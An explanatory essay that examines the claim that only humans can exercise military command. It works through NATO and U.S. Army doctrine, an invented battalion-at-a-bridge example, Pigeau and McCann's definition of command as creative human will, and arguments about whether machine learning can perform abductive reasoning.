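# Can Only Humans Command? The Argument from Judgement, Intuition and Responsibility

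## What command means and what the claim says

In military usage, command is both the authority to direct armed forces and the act of using it. Armies give this authority to individuals, such as the captain of a company, the lieutenant colonel of a battalion or the general of a division. Many soldiers and military theorists hold that only humans, not automated systems, can command, because commanding takes judgement, intuition, inventive thinking and drive, and because a commander must accept responsibility for what follows. The U.S. Army has adopted this human-only claim as doctrine, the official guidance on how its forces operate. According to its *Mission Command* (2019), command "depends on actions only human beings can perform".

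Other writers expect machines to command, or would have humans set the purpose of an operation and leave machines to direct the fighting. Some of the disagreement is real, and some comes from people answering different questions: whether machines could do what commanders do, whether doing it would count as command, and whether anyone should allow it.

### The official definitions

NATO defines command as authority "vested in a member of the armed forces" for directing, coordinating and controlling military forces. This wording appears in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025). The Ministry's *Future of Command and Control* (2017) records an earlier version of the definition, with "an individual" in place of "a member".

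Neither version of the definition mentions humans, but both plainly imply them, because armed forces enlist people and a planning program is equipment. The change of noun seems to be stylistic, since NATO also replaced "his command" with "their command" in the neighbouring definition of control. The formal definition excludes machines only as long as states do not make them members of their armed forces. NATO's commentary explicitly calls command an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that involves personal responsibility and accountability, and it identifies creativity and will as the essence of command.

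NATO defines control as a narrower authority than command. A commander exercises it over part of what subordinate organisations do, and it includes responsibility for carrying out orders, though a staff often does the work. In practice, control consists of the structures and procedures a headquarters uses to carry out command and monitor the results. The UK Ministry of Defence noted in 2017 that "command and control" had no authoritative British or NATO definition. NATO now defines the term as the authority, responsibilities and activities of military commanders in directing and coordinating forces and in implementing orders.

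The U.S. Army also makes a distinction that bears directly on machines. The preface to its *ADP 6-0* (2012) pairs "the art of command" with "the science of control". The 2019 edition dropped both phrases from its list of formally defined terms but kept the idea. Movement rates, fuel consumption and weapons effects belong to the science because staffs can reduce them to numbers and tables, while uncertainty about the enemy and the effect of leadership belong to the art.

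U.S. Army doctrine calls command "more art than science" and control more science than art, which is a difference of degree. Control still needs some art, because a commander has to judge what subordinates can manage and how much will go wrong, and decision making draws on both art and science. The doctrine therefore doesn't quite support a division of labour in which machines take the science and people keep the art.

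### A battalion at a bridge

An invented example helps explain the remaining terms. A brigade commander orders a battalion, several hundred soldiers under a lieutenant colonel, to hold a bridge until Thursday night so that a retreating division can cross the river. The order gives the task and the reason for it, but not where to dig in or where each company should go.

Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and deliberately leaving them to decide how. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) sums it up as "centralised intent and decentralised execution", but mission command delegates decisions as well as execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that the formula can mislead, because even the rigid Russian style of command leaves execution to subordinates.

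The reason in the order is the core of the commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose and desired end that guides decisions the commander cannot make in person. Here the desired end is for the division, but not the enemy, to be across the river. The U.S. Army wants commanders to write the intent themselves and keep it short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. It quotes Field Marshal William Slim, who recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name during the Second World War and that the intention was the only part he drafted himself.

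The staff wrote the rest. Staff officers gather information, work out options and draft orders for a commander, but don't command anyone themselves. The lieutenant colonel's staff at the bridge prepares three candidate plans, called courses of action: defend from the far bank, defend from the near bank, or put one company across and keep the others in reserve. The lieutenant colonel picks the third. NATO's planning sequence has separate stages for developing, analysing and comparing courses of action, followed by another for the commander's decision.

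On Wednesday the radio link to brigade fails, and scouts report enemy engineers at a ford upstream. The order mentions only the bridge. Following it to the letter would let the enemy cross at the ford and cut off the division that the battalion is there to protect, so the lieutenant colonel sends the reserve to the ford without asking anyone. U.S. doctrine requires subordinates to take this kind of initiative.

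Real cases look much the same. During the Falklands campaign of 1982, a British brigade commander whose radios were insecure gave orders face to face before battle, telling the battalions what to do but not how. *To What Extent Has the Theory and Practice of Military Command Changed*, an essay by a student on a British staff course, uses the episode to explain why such orders were necessary. In Sicily in July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones. By the U.S. Army's account, small groups attacked whatever enemy they found, and the most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. Few of those paratroopers held a command of any size. If using judgement to serve someone else's purpose is a large part of commanding, the claim that only humans can command applies well below the rank of general.

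Two more terms come from the debate over autonomous weapons. Suppose an automatic gun covers the road to the bridge. If a soldier must approve each shot, there is a human in the loop. If the gun fires by itself while a soldier watches and can stop it, there is a human on the loop. Both terms describe supervision of particular actions, usually those of a single weapon. They do little to establish who commands the battalion, because a lieutenant colonel can command it without approving each rifle shot.

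### The claim as an argument

The human-only claim usually arrives as an assertion. The paragraph of U.S. doctrine that contains it gives no list of the actions that only humans can perform, and no argument that machines could not perform them. Set out in full, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Exercising command requires knowledge, experience, judgement, intuition, innovative thinking, motivation and acceptance of responsibility.
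2. Only humans have all of these.
3. Therefore only humans can exercise command.

At the bridge, knowledge includes knowing how long a company needs to dig in, and experience might include having seen a river crossing go wrong. The officer uses judgement to decide whether the scouts' report is good enough to justify committing the reserve. Intuition is judgement reached without conscious step-by-step reasoning, perhaps a sense that the attack on the bridge is a feint. Innovative thinking lets the officer devise a defence that the enemy has not met before. Motivation means both the officer's own drive and the ability to motivate tired soldiers. Accepting responsibility means answering for the deaths at the ford.

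The conclusion follows from the premises, and it needs only one item on the list to be both necessary for command and missing from every machine, so a critic has to answer all seven. Most of the items are related, however. The U.S. Army bases judgement on "experience, expertise, and intuition", and it treats intuition as a form of tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and cannot easily write down. It attributes tacit knowledge to individuals, "not technology". If something in a machine could take the place of experience, a critic might be able to answer several items at once. Responsibility is different because it isn't a skill, and no number of victories would show that a machine had accepted it.

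The first premise has its own weakness, because some human commanders have little experience or poor judgement. U.S. doctrine even recommends the systematic comparison of options partly because it gives "inexperienced personnel a logically structured approach". If the premise means that commanding *well* takes these capacities, the argument shows only that machines would command badly. If it means that commanding at all takes them, it wrongly implies that many serving officers have never commanded anyone. This objection doesn't apply to responsibility either, since a bad commander is as responsible as a good one.

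### Three readings of the claim

The claim that only humans can command may be about what the word "command" means, what machines can do, or what anyone ought to permit. Different things would refute it in each case.

**By definition.** On this reading, only a human act counts as command. The Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann define command as a creative expression of human will. By their definition, a machine that defended the bridge and the ford perfectly would have done something other than command, which would need another name. Refuting this reading means showing that the definition picks out the wrong thing, and *To What Extent Has the Theory and Practice of Military Command Changed* offers some support for doing so. It objects that the phrase "authority vested" makes command depend on formal recognition, although armed groups had systems of command long before anyone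 wrote a definition. It cites the historian Martin van Creveld, who treats command as a function: gathering intelligence, making sense of it, selecting objectives, designing courses of action, sending out orders and coordinating their execution. If that is right, whatever performs the function commands, whether or not it is human. The essay does not go that far. It treats artificial intelligence as support for commanders and counts leadership as part of command.

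The definitional reading is the hardest of the three to refute and the least informative. If a machine directed the successful defence of a ford, this reading would rule out calling that command, but the enemy would still have been beaten.

Taken **as a matter of fact**, the claim is that machines lack the capacities command requires, and evidence can count against it. An army could put a machine in the lieutenant colonel's place during an exercise, cut the radio, send engineers to the ford and see what it does with the reserve. One success would prove little, since the machine might have met the same problem in training. Success across many unfamiliar problems would be much stronger evidence against the claim, as would proof that command works well without one of the listed capacities. Repeated failures would support a claim about today's machines, but a claim about all possible machines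 needs an argument about what machines are, because failures cannot establish that no machine will ever succeed.

The claim may instead be that law or morality forbids machines to hold the role, however able they are. Their performance is then mostly irrelevant. The legal claim depends on what the law requires, including the treaty rules under which a responsible person must command an armed force, and states can amend the law. To rebut the moral claim, a critic has to show that the reasons for it fail or that something outweighs them. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* gives one such reason, which is that a court can convict and punish a fallible commander but not a fallible robot. The article upholds this demand for accountability while granting that human decisions are not fundamentally better than those of machines.

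Official texts tend not to separate the readings. NATO's commentary ties command to human activity and to personal accountability in one sentence, which a reader could take as a definition, a statement of fact or a rule. But the readings are independent, so someone can consistently think that machines could do everything a lieutenant colonel does and that armies should never let them.

### Four things a machine might do

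The word "command" also covers jobs of very different sizes. A machine at the bridge might take on any of these:

| Role | What the machine does | What is left to the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Drafts three ways to defend the bridge and ranks them | Choosing, giving orders, answering for the result |
| Choose between plans | Selects one of the three | Giving orders, answering for the result |
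| Direct people or other machines | Orders a company to the ford and sends drones to watch it | Supervising, answering for the result |
| Hold the office of commander | Commands the battalion by appointment | Nothing; no officer holds the post |

Advising commanders is staff work, and machines already do some of it. According to *To What Extent Has the Theory and Practice of Military Command Changed*, the Israeli military's Habsora system combines surveillance data and drone footage to propose targets to brigades and divisions. The claim that only humans can command is compatible with any amount of machine advice, since human staffs have always advised commanders without sharing their authority.

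Advising and choosing are harder to separate in practice than in a table. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that junior leaders under time pressure will probably follow a machine's recommendations without much scrutiny, which blurs decision support into decision automation. This tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence is called automation bias. If the lieutenant colonel has forty seconds and approves the top-ranked plan every time, the machine is choosing even though there is a human in the loop.

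Holding the office differs in kind from the other roles. In the U.S. Army, command includes the legal power to enforce orders and responsibility for the health, welfare, morale and discipline of the troops. Commanders may delegate authority, but they "cannot delegate responsibility". An officer could therefore keep the office while a machine chose every plan and directed every company, and the officer alone would answer for what the battalion did. Under the official definitions, that officer would still be in command. It is much less clear that the officer would be *exercising* command. Someone who says that no machine can command may mean only that a machine could not hold the office, or may mean that it could not do the work.

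## The view that command is human creativity and will

In *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), the Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann start from the exercise of command and treat the office of commander as one way to enable it. They give the fullest statement of the claim that only humans can command, with definitions, examples and a model of what can go wrong.

Their work began in 1993, when they had to set up a research programme on command and control at a military institute in Toronto. After a year of reading, attending conferences and interviewing commanders from all the services, they concluded that nobody agreed on what the terms meant. NATO's definitions of command and control each relied partly on the other term. They decided to start again from a "fundamental assumption" that only humans command. They write that only humans think flexibly enough to solve the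 unexpected problems of an operation, accept responsibility for success or failure, and have the drive to turn a passable performance into an outstanding one. They think this is self-evident, and are surprised that people had put so little effort into working out its implications.

### What procedures leave over

Pigeau and McCann identify command by asking what remains once all control is taken away. They count as control every structure and process that an army sets up to carry out its missions safely and efficiently: standing procedures, rules for opening fire, military law, maps, weapons, plans, and even the chain of command. A thermostat is a very simple control system that compares a room's temperature with a target and corrects the difference. At the bridge, control includes the brigade's written order, the radio schedule and the drill for digging in.

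Structures and processes help by limiting the options. A battalion with a drill for defending a river need not consider every conceivable way of defending one. But they also reduce flexibility, since any procedure rules out many others, one of which might have suited the situation better. Designers of a complex system, such as air defence, build in many assumptions about the typical enemy and terrain. Those assumptions never match a real operation exactly, so someone has to notice the mismatch and respond to it.

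A 1996 U.S. Air Force exercise shows what creativity in command can involve. In *Rethinking Command & Control*, Curts and Campbell (2006), both retired American naval officers, quote a general's account of how a headquarters could not send out its orders for air strikes because the licence on a piece of commercial software had expired. The manufacturer no longer employed the programmer who had written the lockout and had no record of how it worked. The staff found the programmer through the phone book and learned how to undo it. Curts and Campbell conclude that the military needs stricter controls on commercial software. That may be right, but the staff rescued the exercise by improvising.

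Pigeau and McCann argue that creativity and will are what is left over after control. They define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission", and control as the set of structures and processes that command devises "to enable it and to manage risk". The 1999 version of the definition of control, which Curts and Campbell reproduce, mentioned only managing risk. Adding "to enable it" makes control a means of commanding as well as a restraint on it.

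Pigeau and McCann cite a psychologist's definition of a creative act as one that is original, fits the problem and gets carried through. They include everyday acts such as finding a different route home from work. Without creativity, they argue, a commander could only treat each new problem as an instance of an old one. Will is the capacity to reach one's own decision and act on it despite opposition. It requires motivation and also opportunity, meaning the resources and freedom to act. Pigeau and McCann quote a Canadian general, Raymond Crabbe, for whom will meant staying fixed on the mission and making sure that "impediments do not become showstoppers".

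### Who is commanding?

Workers on a car assembly line who are in dispute with their employer may work to rule, doing only what their written duties require. Production slows or stops, because no rulebook covers all the small problems that workers normally sort out unasked. The workers are as inventive as before, but they have withdrawn their motivation. Pigeau and McCann take this to show that creativity is not enough without will, and that even a fairly predictable place like a car factory cannot run on procedures alone.

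The strike shows that something has to fill the gaps between the rules, which is a narrower conclusion than that only humans can command. A machine that could only follow the rulebook would be permanently working to rule. People were the only candidates for filling the gaps on an assembly line, but the example gives no reason to think that a machine able to recognise and fill them is impossible.

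On Pigeau and McCann's account, a platoon commander who receives an order from the company commander and passes it on unchanged to a sergeant is controlling, not commanding. The platoon commander would be commanding only if he or she interpreted the order and altered it to suit the situation. By contrast, the pilot of a single-seat fighter, or a soldier cut off from the unit, commands without having anyone to give orders to. Pigeau and McCann regard this as perhaps their most controversial result. Their definition doesn't restrict command to commanders, so any soldier can command, and the post of commander is the position in which an army expects and authorises it. The definition also doesn't require a state's permission. They describe the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they call tragic and immoral, as "perfect examples" of the creative expression of human will.

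A soldier deciding when to fire a rifle is also exercising command, because the soldier has to ask whether the conditions are right, whether it is safe, and whether he or she is ready to accept responsibility for hitting or missing. Continuing to fire at the same target, watching where the shots land and correcting the aim, is control. If a second person tells the soldier when to start and stop firing, that person commands and the soldier only controls.

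The rifle example fits the definition less well than the other cases, because pulling a trigger at the right moment takes little originality. An automatic gun covering the road to the bridge could check the conditions and apply a test of safety. It is not obvious that the gun could accept responsibility for the shot, so the example seems to depend much more on responsibility than on creativity, although the definition mentions only creativity and will.

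An officer who approves every machine-made plan is also a hard case. Passing a plan on unchanged resembles relaying an order, which is control. But Pigeau and McCann count starting and stopping an operation among the acts of commanding, and the officer does start it. A sensible way to apply their idea is to ask what the officer would have done with a bad plan. The officer is commanding if they would have changed or rejected it, even if every plan they actually receive is good, but is merely relaying plans if they would have approved it anyway.

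### Competency, authority and responsibility

If every soldier can command, an army needs a way to decide how much command to entrust to each of them. Too little restraint brings chaos, but an army can also restrain its soldiers too much. Pigeau and McCann take an example from van Creveld, in which a company commander in Vietnam fought on the ground while the battalion commander watched from a helicopter, the brigade commander circled above, and the division commander flew higher still. To decide how much command each soldier should have, they propose a model with three dimensions.

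**Competency** covers four kinds of ability. Physical competency includes health, endurance and coordination as well as strength. Intellectual competency is the ability to plan, reason, judge risks and, because no two missions are alike, think creatively. Emotional competency is the resilience to live with fear, guilt and the possible consequences of one's decisions. Officers need interpersonal competency to deal with subordinates, superiors and journalists, and it depends on trust, empathy and the ability to put ideas into words. Armies test and train physical and intellectual competency extensively, but put much less effort into the emotional and interpersonal kinds.

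**Authority** is the power to act, together with its scope and the resources that go with it. Legal authority comes from a government, and in an army it includes the power to knowingly send people into danger. Personal authority comes from peers and subordinates, who grant it to someone whose experience, character and example they respect. General Matthew Ridgway thought soldiers' spirits improved when they saw their commander out in the same snow and mud. A guerrilla leader may have almost nothing except personal authority. An officer with only legal authority can still command, though in a limited and rigid way.

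**Responsibility** also has two parts. Extrinsic responsibility is a person's willingness to be held accountable to both superiors and followers. A superior can list everything a subordinate must answer for, but there is no extrinsic responsibility until the subordinate accepts that accountability. Intrinsic responsibility is the obligation people feel towards the mission of their own accord, and is associated with honour, loyalty and duty. Pigeau and McCann consider it the most fundamental part of the model because they see it as the source of all motivation, and therefore of the drive to be creative.

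Holding competency fixed, they divide the combinations of authority and responsibility into quadrants:

| | Accepts little responsibility | Accepts much responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Much authority** | Dangerous command | Balanced command, at its maximum |
| **Little authority** | Balanced command, at its minimum | Ineffectual command |

They place a new recruit at the bottom left, with little power and little responsibility. Their example of ineffectual command is Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general in charge of the United Nations force in Rwanda, who felt an extremely strong obligation to the mission but was not given the power to carry it out. Someone in that position cannot do the job properly, feels responsible for failing and comes under great psychological pressure. As examples of dangerous command, they cite abuses such as the 1968 My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers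 killed Vietnamese villagers.

The third axis is competency. As it increases, authority and responsibility should increase with it. The desirable combinations therefore form a diagonal band from the recruit, who has little of all three, to the general, who has a lot. Pigeau and McCann call this band the balanced command envelope. People with more authority than competence are a risk to others, while able people with too little authority get bored and may leave. A short period just outside the envelope can be useful, as when an acting appointment pushes an officer to learn. The model gives no units for its axes, and Pigeau and McCann say it is an empirical question whether the band is straight or curved. The model is a way of organising judgements about people, and nobody could use it to calculate whether a particular major is ready to command a battalion.

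### An air-defence system in the quadrants

Pigeau and McCann apply the model to automated systems in general. Suppose, for example, that missile launchers guard an airfield and an attack would leave twenty seconds to respond. A captain couldn't examine every object on the screen in that time, so the army puts the captain on the loop, with only a switch to stop the firing.

The system now has considerable authority, meaning the power and weapons to act, but it accepts no responsibility, because in Pigeau and McCann's view automated systems cannot. Much authority without responsibility is dangerous command. The captain, who used to decide when to fire, still answers for every missile but no longer decides on most of them, which moves the captain towards ineffectual command and the predicament of Dallaire. The decision to delegate has caused both problems. Pigeau and McCann do not conclude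 that armies should never delegate in this way, only that they must consider the repercussions carefully.

This argument is stronger about the captain than about the machine, where it conflicts with its own definitions. The chart's axes measure command capability, defined as the potential for the creative expression of *human* will. If only humans can command, the launchers have no such potential and don't belong on the chart, even as examples of dangerous command. If they do belong on it, then something other than a human can command, even if only badly. The most charitable interpretation is that "dangerous command" describes the whole arrangement, in which power has passed to something that nobody's sense of responsibility can control.

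A machine that does not accept responsibility may also not be dangerous in the same way as an officer who refuses to. The officer may abuse power, and armies respond to that with courts and punishment. A missile launcher is dangerous because its designers' assumptions may not fit the situation, so that it fires at an airliner, for example, and the threat of a trial will not make it more careful. Philosophers dispute whether any machine could accept responsibility, but a machine can accept none and still do little harm, as a thermostat does.

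How much authority the captain has lost depends largely on who made the decisions beforehand. Pigeau and McCann count setting the conditions for starting and stopping an action as commanding, so whoever chose the sector, decided what would count as hostile and switched the system on exercised command in advance. A captain who did all this and can change the settings has lost little authority. But "ineffectual" is about right for a captain who has only a switch and twenty seconds to use it because the manufacturer and a distant headquarters decided everything else.

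In that second case it would be wrong to leave the captain to answer alone. The Canadian Army's *Command* (2018) quotes the public inquiry into Canada's mission in Somalia, which gave a fuller version of the rule that commanders cannot delegate responsibility. Under this version, superiors answer for deciding to delegate, choosing the delegate and keeping control afterwards, as well as for what the delegate does. The inquiry meant human delegates, but applied to the launchers, its principle would put a good part of the responsibility on the headquarters, which held the authority.

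### Taking out the word "human"

Pigeau and McCann accused NATO of circular definitions, but they are open to the same charge. They assume that only humans command, write the word "human" into their definition of command, and then list as one of its implications that it "embodies our assumption" that only humans command. They are open about this, and in their conclusion they call the claim an axiom. But an axiom is a starting assumption, so this argument gives doubters no reason to accept that command is exclusively human.

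Alongside the definition, they also claim that only humans possess the *degree* of purposefulness and the *degree* of creativity that missions demand. A difference of degree is an empirical matter, and a machine might close it. The research on creativity that they cite is about people, and they report no comparison with machines, so the empirical claim rests mainly on how obvious it seemed in 2002. They also observe that weapons and doctrine do not produce themselves. That explains where control systems come from, but not what such systems can do once they exist. Similarly, instructors trained the lieutenant colonel, but it doesn't follow that they thought of sending the reserve to the ford. They give devising candidate courses of action as an example of planning that needs human creativity, and a program that drafts usable ones has taken over that step.

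If the definition reads "the creative expression of will necessary to accomplish the mission", much of it can be tested. An umpire could judge from a machine's handling of the ford whether its plan was new, whether it suited the problem and whether the machine carried it through. An army can grant opportunity. Motivation is much harder to judge. A machine that kept trying new ways to save the division after the first few had failed would, as far as an observer could tell, meet Crabbe's description of will. But Pigeau and McCann trace motivation to a felt obligation, to honour and duty. If will requires this felt obligation, persistence isn't enough, and no exercise would settle whether the machine had it.

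Accountability cannot fill the gap, because in their quadrants someone with authority who refuses to be held accountable still commands, though dangerously. By the same reasoning, a machine's inability to answer for its actions would be a strong reason not to give it command, but would not show that it was unable to command. Without the word "human", the claim that machines can't command has to rest on their lacking either creativity, which we can test for, or the inner side of motivation, which we may not be able to test for.

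The best reply to these objections is that Pigeau and McCann wrote their definition to start a research programme. They describe definitions as anchors for deriving new ideas and hypotheses, and such a definition should be judged by the work it helps people do. Theirs draws attention to subjects that researchers on command had neglected, such as emotional resilience and the motivation of junior soldiers. For an engineer, it implies that a new system exists to help people command, and that anyone who automates a decision should check what has happened to the authority of the person who will answer for it. The captain at the airfield could benefit from that advice whether or not machines can be creative.

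This is a good defence of the definition, but it means the definition can't be used as evidence about machines. Reserving the word "command" for people is a reasonable way to keep designers thinking about them, but it can't support the prediction that an automated headquarters would lose. It may also make an army slow to notice when a machine is making all the decisions, because the army has already settled by definition that machines never command. Pigeau and McCann did notice, but only by putting automated systems on a chart where, strictly speaking, they did not belong.

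### What others did with the model

Later writers have mostly borrowed from the framework without testing its central assumption. Curts and Campbell present its definitions as highlighting the human side of command and reducing control to a supporting role, and suggest that today's militaries may need a little more of that human side and a little less control. The *Conceptual Framework* (2020) from NATO's centre of expertise on command and control (C2COE) takes from it the observation that adopting a structure makes a problem small enough to manage. That observation belongs to the theory of control, and someone who thinks that machines can command could accept it.

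The Canadian Army took much more from the two scientists' work. Its doctrine acknowledges drawing on it extensively and adopts the four kinds of competency, the split between legal and personal authority, and the balanced envelope. But it keeps NATO's definition of command as authority, and adds that commanders exercise this authority through the creative expression of human will. It also vests command in a single individual, which limits the idea that any soldier can command. One highlighted passage, credited to Pigeau and McCann, drops the word "human" and calls command "the expression of creativity and will of the commander". The doctrine also warns of dangerous command, but only where an army gives power to an officer who won't accept responsibility for it. It advises that successful commanders must embrace technology, admit how much they depend on it and guard against information overload.

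Research on orders shows that command in this sense is hard to measure. Keith Stewart's *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009) uses the framework to study how a commander's intent reaches subordinates. In one experiment that Stewart reviews, the American officer Lawrence Shattuck had company commanders write orders based on a battalion's order and then respond to unexpected changes in the situation. The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in only 17 of 32 cases, and the researchers later threw out six of the 17. In three of those six, the company commander had made a substantially different decision, which the battalion commander accepted because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

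Stewart objects that the experiment seems to have tested whether subordinates chose the solution their superior had in mind, when it could have tested whether they stayed within the bounds of the superior's intent. Some of the 15 failures may have been good decisions. The objection matters for any trial of a machine in a commander's place, because a program that reproduced the battalion commander's answer every time would have had a perfect score, though Pigeau and McCann could fairly say that it had only relayed an order.

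## The view that war needs reasoning machines lack

Pigeau and McCann thought it self-evident that machines lack the creativity missions demand. Hunter and Bowen (2023), who work in international relations, argue for a similar claim in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They hold that command depends on a kind of inference that machine learning, the technique of fitting a program to examples, does not perform. If they are right, better engineering won't remove the obstacle, because it lies in the logic of the technique.

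### An empty bridge

Suppose the battalion from the earlier example is now advancing, and its scouts find that the enemy has left a bridge undefended. The lieutenant colonel could reason about this in three ways.

**Deduction** draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. For example, captured orders might tell enemy units to guard every bridge they plan to use again, and nobody is guarding this one. If the enemy is following those orders, it does not plan to use this bridge again.

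**Induction** generalises from past cases. The enemy had simply abandoned seventeen of the twenty bridges it left undefended earlier in the campaign, so it has probably abandoned this undefended bridge too. That conclusion could be false even if the count is right.

**Abduction** starts from a surprising fact and proposes something that would explain it. For example, the bridge is unguarded even though it carries the only good road for thirty kilometres. Perhaps the enemy has run out of troops, or the relief got lost in the dark, or the enemy wants the battalion on the far bank, within range of its guns. *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence* (Omar and AlAhmad, 2026) sets out the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account, in which such a hypothesis is only a candidate. The next step is to work out what else would be true if it were correct,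 then check. If the bridge is a trap, there should be guns within range of the far bank.

Twenty safe crossings of empty bridges are weak evidence that the next empty bridge is not a trap. An enemy who has watched the battalion cross empty bridges has a good reason to leave the next one empty as bait, and the bait works better the more reliable the pattern has been.

Hunter and Bowen's argument runs as follows:

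1. The nature of war demands decisions that rest on abduction.
2. Machine learning relies on induction.
3. Neither kind of inference can stand in for the other.
4. Therefore machine learning is of limited use in command, and more data or computing power will not change that.

The lieutenant colonel could use records of twenty thousand bridges to calculate very precisely how often this enemy abandons them, but would still need to know why this bridge is empty today.

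Hunter and Bowen's conclusion covers tactics as well as strategy, so it applies to a lieutenant colonel as much as to a general. Two other sceptics, writing on naval warfare, had objected to comparisons between war and the board game Go. They remarked that "AlphaGo ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy", but seemed to accept that a machine might have some tactical sense. Hunter and Bowen agree with the remark but call the position "not pessimistic enough", because it leaves the logic of the machine's decisions unexamined.

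### How a system learns and how it reasons

The second premise is a fair description of training. Machine learning adjusts a program's internal settings until its outputs fit a set of examples, which is a form of induction. But it doesn't follow that the finished program can only do induction. Programs that learned from examples of mathematical proofs can write new ones, and checking software can confirm that every step is deductive. Students also learn much of their logic from worked examples, and they are still capable of deduction. Hunter and Bowen need the further premise that a system can only perform the kind of inference that produced it. This seems false for deduction, so they would have to explain why abduction is different.

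The best explanation is probably that abduction involves coming up with something new. The word covers two activities, however: thinking of possible explanations, and choosing the best of those available. The choosing can be a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the lieutenant colonel starts with a 0.6 chance that the enemy is short of troops, 0.3 that the relief got lost and 0.1 that the bridge is a trap. Scouts then report that enemy guns moved overnight to cover the far bank. The officer thinks that the chance of such a move is 0.8 if the bridge is a trap, but only 0.1 on either of the other explanations. Multiplying each starting chance by the chance of the new evidence gives:

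| Explanation | Starting chance | Chance of the gun movement | Product | Revised chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of troops | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Relief got lost | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Trap | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

The revised chance of each explanation is its product divided by the total, 0.17. The trap has gone from the least likely explanation to the most likely. A computer can do this calculation as well as an officer.

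The sum can't produce an explanation that nobody listed. If the bridge is empty because its garrison mutinied, reweighing the other three explanations won't reveal that. So the argument is strongest when "abduction" means thinking of the explanation in the first place.

Machines seem able to contribute even to abduction, since language models readily produce candidate explanations. Omar and AlAhmad accept that such output can be "functionally analogous" to the hypothesis-forming part of abduction. They deny that it amounts to abduction in Peirce's full sense, because that also involves weighing evidence, answering criticism and deciding which ideas deserve pursuit, which they assign to communities of human inquirers. A battalion staff is such a community, so on their view a machine could propose the mutiny as an explanation and the staff could check it, which would already make the machine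 quite useful.

The third premise also depends on one side of an unresolved philosophical debate. Aizawa (2026), in *A Material Theory of Abduction*, discusses how Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley supported their hypothesis about sodium ions in nerve signals by pointing to what it explained. Aizawa counts this as abduction, but has to defend that reading against the philosopher John Norton's critique of inference to the best explanation. If explanations get their support from ordinary inductive evidence, abduction and induction are much less distinct than the argument requires.

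People who test language models treat the models' capacity for abduction as an empirical question. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, call it "poorly understood", and Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) call it relatively underexplored. Poor test results would show that particular systems are bad at abduction, but not that the method rules it out.

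Hunter and Bowen also argue from undecidability, which they describe in a footnote as the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure can give the right answer in every case. They cite a 2019 proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering can encode any computation, so no program can work out the winner from every possible position. War is surely no simpler than a card game. But the proof is just as much of a problem for people, unless human thought can do something that no computation can, which nobody has shown. A player can also win most games without being able to solve every possible position, and the lieutenant colonel only has to decide better than the enemy does, and in time.

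### From narrow AI to general models

Hunter and Bowen equate machine learning with "narrow" AI and contrast it with "general" AI, which they say exists only in science fiction. Relying on Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI*, they add that no known research programme could lead to general AI. Several of the systems they discuss, such as the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, fit the narrow label well.

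Current general models fit neither label. The same model can translate an intercepted message, draft an order and write software. An agent, a model that can act as well as produce text, can request a drone flight over the bridge, read the result and change its plan. Unlike a table of past frequencies, this process at least resembles Peirce's cycle of guessing and checking. The resemblance doesn't make the agent a good commander, but a critique based on single-purpose systems has to be made again for general models.

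*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a criticism of one type of military AI will not always apply to another, and asks critics to specify which system they mean. Some of the worries do apply to a general model, since it too has learned from the past and an enemy can study it for blind spots. These are reasons to expect failures, perhaps serious ones, but they don't prove that the model lacks a form of reasoning.

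Machine learning isn't the only option either. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues 'Abductive' Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) described American defence and intelligence agencies "pouring funding" into software meant to gather evidence and help analysts form competing hypotheses about what an enemy intends. The funding isn't evidence that the software worked, but an argument about what machine learning can do doesn't settle what other designs can do, alone or combined with it.

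Hunter and Bowen were still defending the thesis in a May 2025 podcast interview, Angry Planet's *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, whose list of topics includes the narrow definition of AI and the line "They don't even have an animal's intelligence". According to the programme's description, they skewer the idea that AI will *ever* make command decisions. Their 2023 argument rules this out only if all future AI is narrow in their sense, and they do not appear to have published a reply to the objection that general models are different.

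### The same forecast, opposite orders

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) concede much more to machines and still conclude that AI makes people more important in war. Avi Goldfarb works on the economics of AI and Jon Lindsay on technology and military power. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), defines prediction as filling in missing information from the available data, and judgement as the "specification of payoffs", or deciding how much each outcome is worth. This is narrower than the everyday sense of judgement, which includes deciding whether to believe the scouts.

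Why the bridge is empty is a piece of missing information, so on these definitions working it out counts as prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument would therefore still hold even if machines became excellent at abduction.

The standard way to combine the two is expected value, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and adds up the results:

Expected value = (chance of success × value of success) + (chance of failure × value of failure)

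Suppose a machine forecasts a 0.7 chance that an attack across the bridge will succeed. Success is worth 10, failure is worth −20, and holding the present position is worth 0. Attacking then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 7 − 6 = 1, so the battalion should attack. If failure is worth −30 instead, the expected value is 7 − 9 = −2, and the battalion should hold. Two officers could therefore accept the same forecast, do the arithmetic correctly and give opposite orders because they value failure differently.

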